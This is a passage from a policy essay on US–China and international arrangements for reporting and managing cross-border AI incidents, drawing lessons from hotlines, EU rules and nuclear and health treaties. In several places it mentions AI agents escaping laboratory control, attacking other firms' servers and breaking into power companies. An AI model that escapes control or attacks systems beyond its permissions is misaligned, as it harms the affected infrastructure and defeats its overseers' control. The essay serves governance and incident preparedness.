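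That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could help in a crisis, because a warning is useless if an automated system retaliates before anyone reads it. China's state news agency gave a more general version, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

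It is unclear whether the Shenzhen talks counted as the exchange due by November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, though officials may have met privately.

On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump also said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. His position is compatible with an incident channel, which doesn't restrict what anyone may build. But it makes the channel less likely to grow into joint rules or a binding duty to report.

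### What a hotline can and cannot do

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments installed a direct line the following year. It carried typed messages instead of speech, which gave translators time to get the wording right.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. When American aircraft took off from a carrier to help, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the aircraft were joining the war. An American president about to shut down a cloud region might want to send Beijing a similar message.

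Either side can lie over a hotline. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, and Carter publicly called the explanation false. Governments also can't use a hotline to share facts they don't have. In July, even OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

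A government can also refuse to answer. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended its hotline with the United States in August 2022, after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made limited use of it afterwards. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China has tended to close military channels when relations are at their worst, which is also when an AI incident would be most dangerous.

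The US and Chinese militaries are trying again, with a new working group on crisis communication that met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. A separate AI channel has an advantage over a military line because Beijing could keep it open as a technical service even if it suspended military contacts in protest.

Regular use of a crisis line would make governments less tempted to suspend it and failures easier to notice. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature. From 1988 the two countries also had nuclear risk reduction centres, staffed around the clock, which exchanged routine notices such as warnings of missile tests. These centres are probably a better model for AI than a line between presidents, since most of the messages would be lists of addresses and files for engineers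 to check. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact in its title. Washington and Beijing could begin by exchanging a harmless test report every week.

### Rehearsing with allies

Allies respond more readily than rivals, but they may need help at the same time. For example, RAND ran its Cyber Surprise exercise, which included a typhoon near Taiwan, six times. Its players would have had good reason to send warnings to Japan, identifiers to Taiwan and an assurance to China on the same day. If the United States also sent ships to help Taiwan prepare for the storm, Beijing might doubt the assurance.

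The players acted as American officials, so the exercise can show what the United States might want from Taiwan or Japan, but not whether either would agree. Taiwan, for example, might reasonably keep its cyber specialists at home during the storm, even if the Americans badly wanted their logs.

Canada has considered the problem as a country with less control over the leading AI companies. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives.

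*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop that considered five possible situations in 2030. In the mildest, AI has barely improved. In another, people depend on capable AI systems that they can mostly control, but society has become vulnerable to failures. The other three involve superintelligent AI, which far exceeds human ability: several controllable systems in competition, one controllable system with no rival, or systems that nobody can control.

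Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that managing these risks will probably require cooperation between rival AI powers. If the United States and China won't cooperate yet, they want other governments to build the foundations of agreements that the two could join later. They also suggest that the leading powers consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation". If one country disabled an agent on another's servers, for example, both would benefit from having already agreed what counts as a limited operation.

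The workshop looked years ahead, so it offers little guidance for the first night of a crisis. The published scenarios and advice also draw on a paper that participants received beforehand, and participants may not all agree with them. Still, drafting agreements without waiting for the United States or China is practical. Canada and Portugal, for example, could already agree on whom to call and which logs to preserve.

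### The European Union's arrangements

The EU comes closest to a working system for cross-border incidents. Under its NIS2 directive, power companies, hospitals and other important organisations must send their national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident. They must state in the warning whether the incident could affect other countries, and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

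National technical teams then share details through one network, while senior cyber officials coordinate the response to large incidents through another, EU-CyCLONe. If the consequences spread well beyond computers, ambassadors from the member states can meet under the EU's political crisis arrangements. DORA, a separate law for the financial sector, uses numerical tests of severity, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. Officials can apply these numbers much faster than a phrase like "serious harm to property".

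Gomez and colleagues point out that these systems would catch an AI incident only if it looked like a cyber or financial one. The AI Act has its own reporting route to the European Commission's AI Office and allows for coordination when risks spread across borders, but it sets no test for whether an incident is spreading that way. If an AI agent disabled hospitals in Spain and Italy, the hospitals would report to cyber authorities and the model's provider would report to the AI Office, and somebody would have to notice that the reports described the same incident.

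The EU's arrangements also apply only within the EU. British or American officials would have to rely on separate agreements or personal contacts, even if the model came from California and the most useful logs were in London.

### Chatham House's proposals

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that binding global rules are close to impossible for now. Washington has little reason to restrain its companies, and Beijing won't let outsiders inspect its models. A crisis might change their minds, but only briefly, so governments should prepare agreements and teams before it comes.

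Their main proposal is to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties in separate parts, so that negotiators can use whichever ones fit the crisis. They cite a draft agreement on reducing hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. It was ready years before there was political support for it, which helped countries adopt the Kigali Amendment quickly in 2016.

A treaty would probably come too late for the first week of an AI crisis, but a shorter agreement might be ready in time. Two allies could draft a one-page form in advance for a host country to authorize a named foreign team to remove a particular AI agent from particular servers. During the crisis, a minister would then have to approve only the details.

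Wilkinson and colleagues also want to give national AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis, and to create rapid-response teams among allies that already share intelligence. The institutes test models together and have agreements with leading developers, so it would be sensible to base the teams there. But a joint team would draw on the same few specialists that each country might need at home.

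Wilkinson and colleagues suggest several smaller countries, including Singapore, Switzerland and Qatar, as neutral places for talks. One of these countries might also pass technical identifiers between Washington and Beijing when neither wants to be seen asking the other for help.

The paper may be too pessimistic about small agreements. Six months after it appeared, the United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel without an AI disaster forcing them to. But Trump's speech in Shenzhen supports the paper's doubts about binding rules.

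### Lessons from nuclear accidents and epidemics

Treaties already require governments to warn one another about two other dangers that cross borders, nuclear accidents and outbreaks of disease. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, took their modern form in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS.

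| | Nuclear accident convention | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country | Any case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human flu; or an event that meets at least two of four tests |
| Deadline | At once, with no set number of hours | 24 hours after the national authorities assess the event, which they must do within 48 hours |
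| Who receives the report | Affected countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The WHO |
| Penalty for silence | None | None |

The four health tests are whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it might spread abroad and whether it might lead to travel or trade restrictions. A health official can apply them without knowing the cause. The trigger for reporting nuclear accidents is narrower, and reporting is voluntary for accidents involving nuclear weapons.

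Both systems have a mixed record. When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan began informing the IAEA within hours. But in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported an accident. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, and Russia denied responsibility. The radiation was too weak to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, so the convention may not have required a report. Because it requires one only in narrow circumstances, whoever was responsible had an easy excuse for not reporting.

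The WHO learned of Covid-19 from a notice that health officials in Wuhan had posted online on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations call for a first response within 24 hours. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the weak global response on disputes over the virus's origin, politicised expertise and the WHO's lack of enforcement powers. The United States left the organisation in January 2026, which makes the WHO a less dependable place for the United States and China to share warnings.

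An AI agreement could usefully include a short list of events that countries must always report, as they must with certain diseases. The three immediate triggers try to do this. The agreement could also copy the WHO's power to follow up reports from sources other than governments, so that a warning from Hugging Face would count even if the American government had said nothing. But a reporting deadline for governments would do little good if a company told them late, as OpenAI did in Australia.

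### Whether rivals will hide incidents

A Chinese official who learned that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai would have strong reasons to keep quiet. Reporting the escape would reveal how capable the laboratory's models were and how poorly the laboratory controlled them. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips days before the Shenzhen summit, and it might cite the escape as a reason to tighten them again. American officials would have similar doubts about telling Beijing that an agent had escaped from a Pentagon contractor.

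A government that reports a threat quickly can suffer for it. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and their government promptly told the WHO. Within two days, Britain, the United States and many European countries had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa.

But rivals have also warned each other when silence seemed more dangerous. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. In February 2023, Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. It said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches, since it had little to gain from letting Americans mistake a test for an attack.

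Whether a government discloses an incident therefore depends largely on whether its rival would notice anyway. If the agent stayed inside China, Beijing could probably hide the incident with little risk. If it was breaking into American power companies, Washington would see the attack and might blame the Chinese government, so admitting the escape could be safer. Similarly, Wilkinson and colleagues' study of past crises found that cooperation was more likely when the harm affected all the major powers alike.

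Rivals will probably hide the incidents they think they can contain and report some of the others late. A laboratory that has just lost control of an AI agent is likely to believe for the first day or two that it can regain control, and the agent can do a lot of damage in that time. The United States and China could make early reports more likely by promising not to use a prompt report as grounds for new sanctions or export controls. Either could break that promise, but it would know that the other might not report its next incident.
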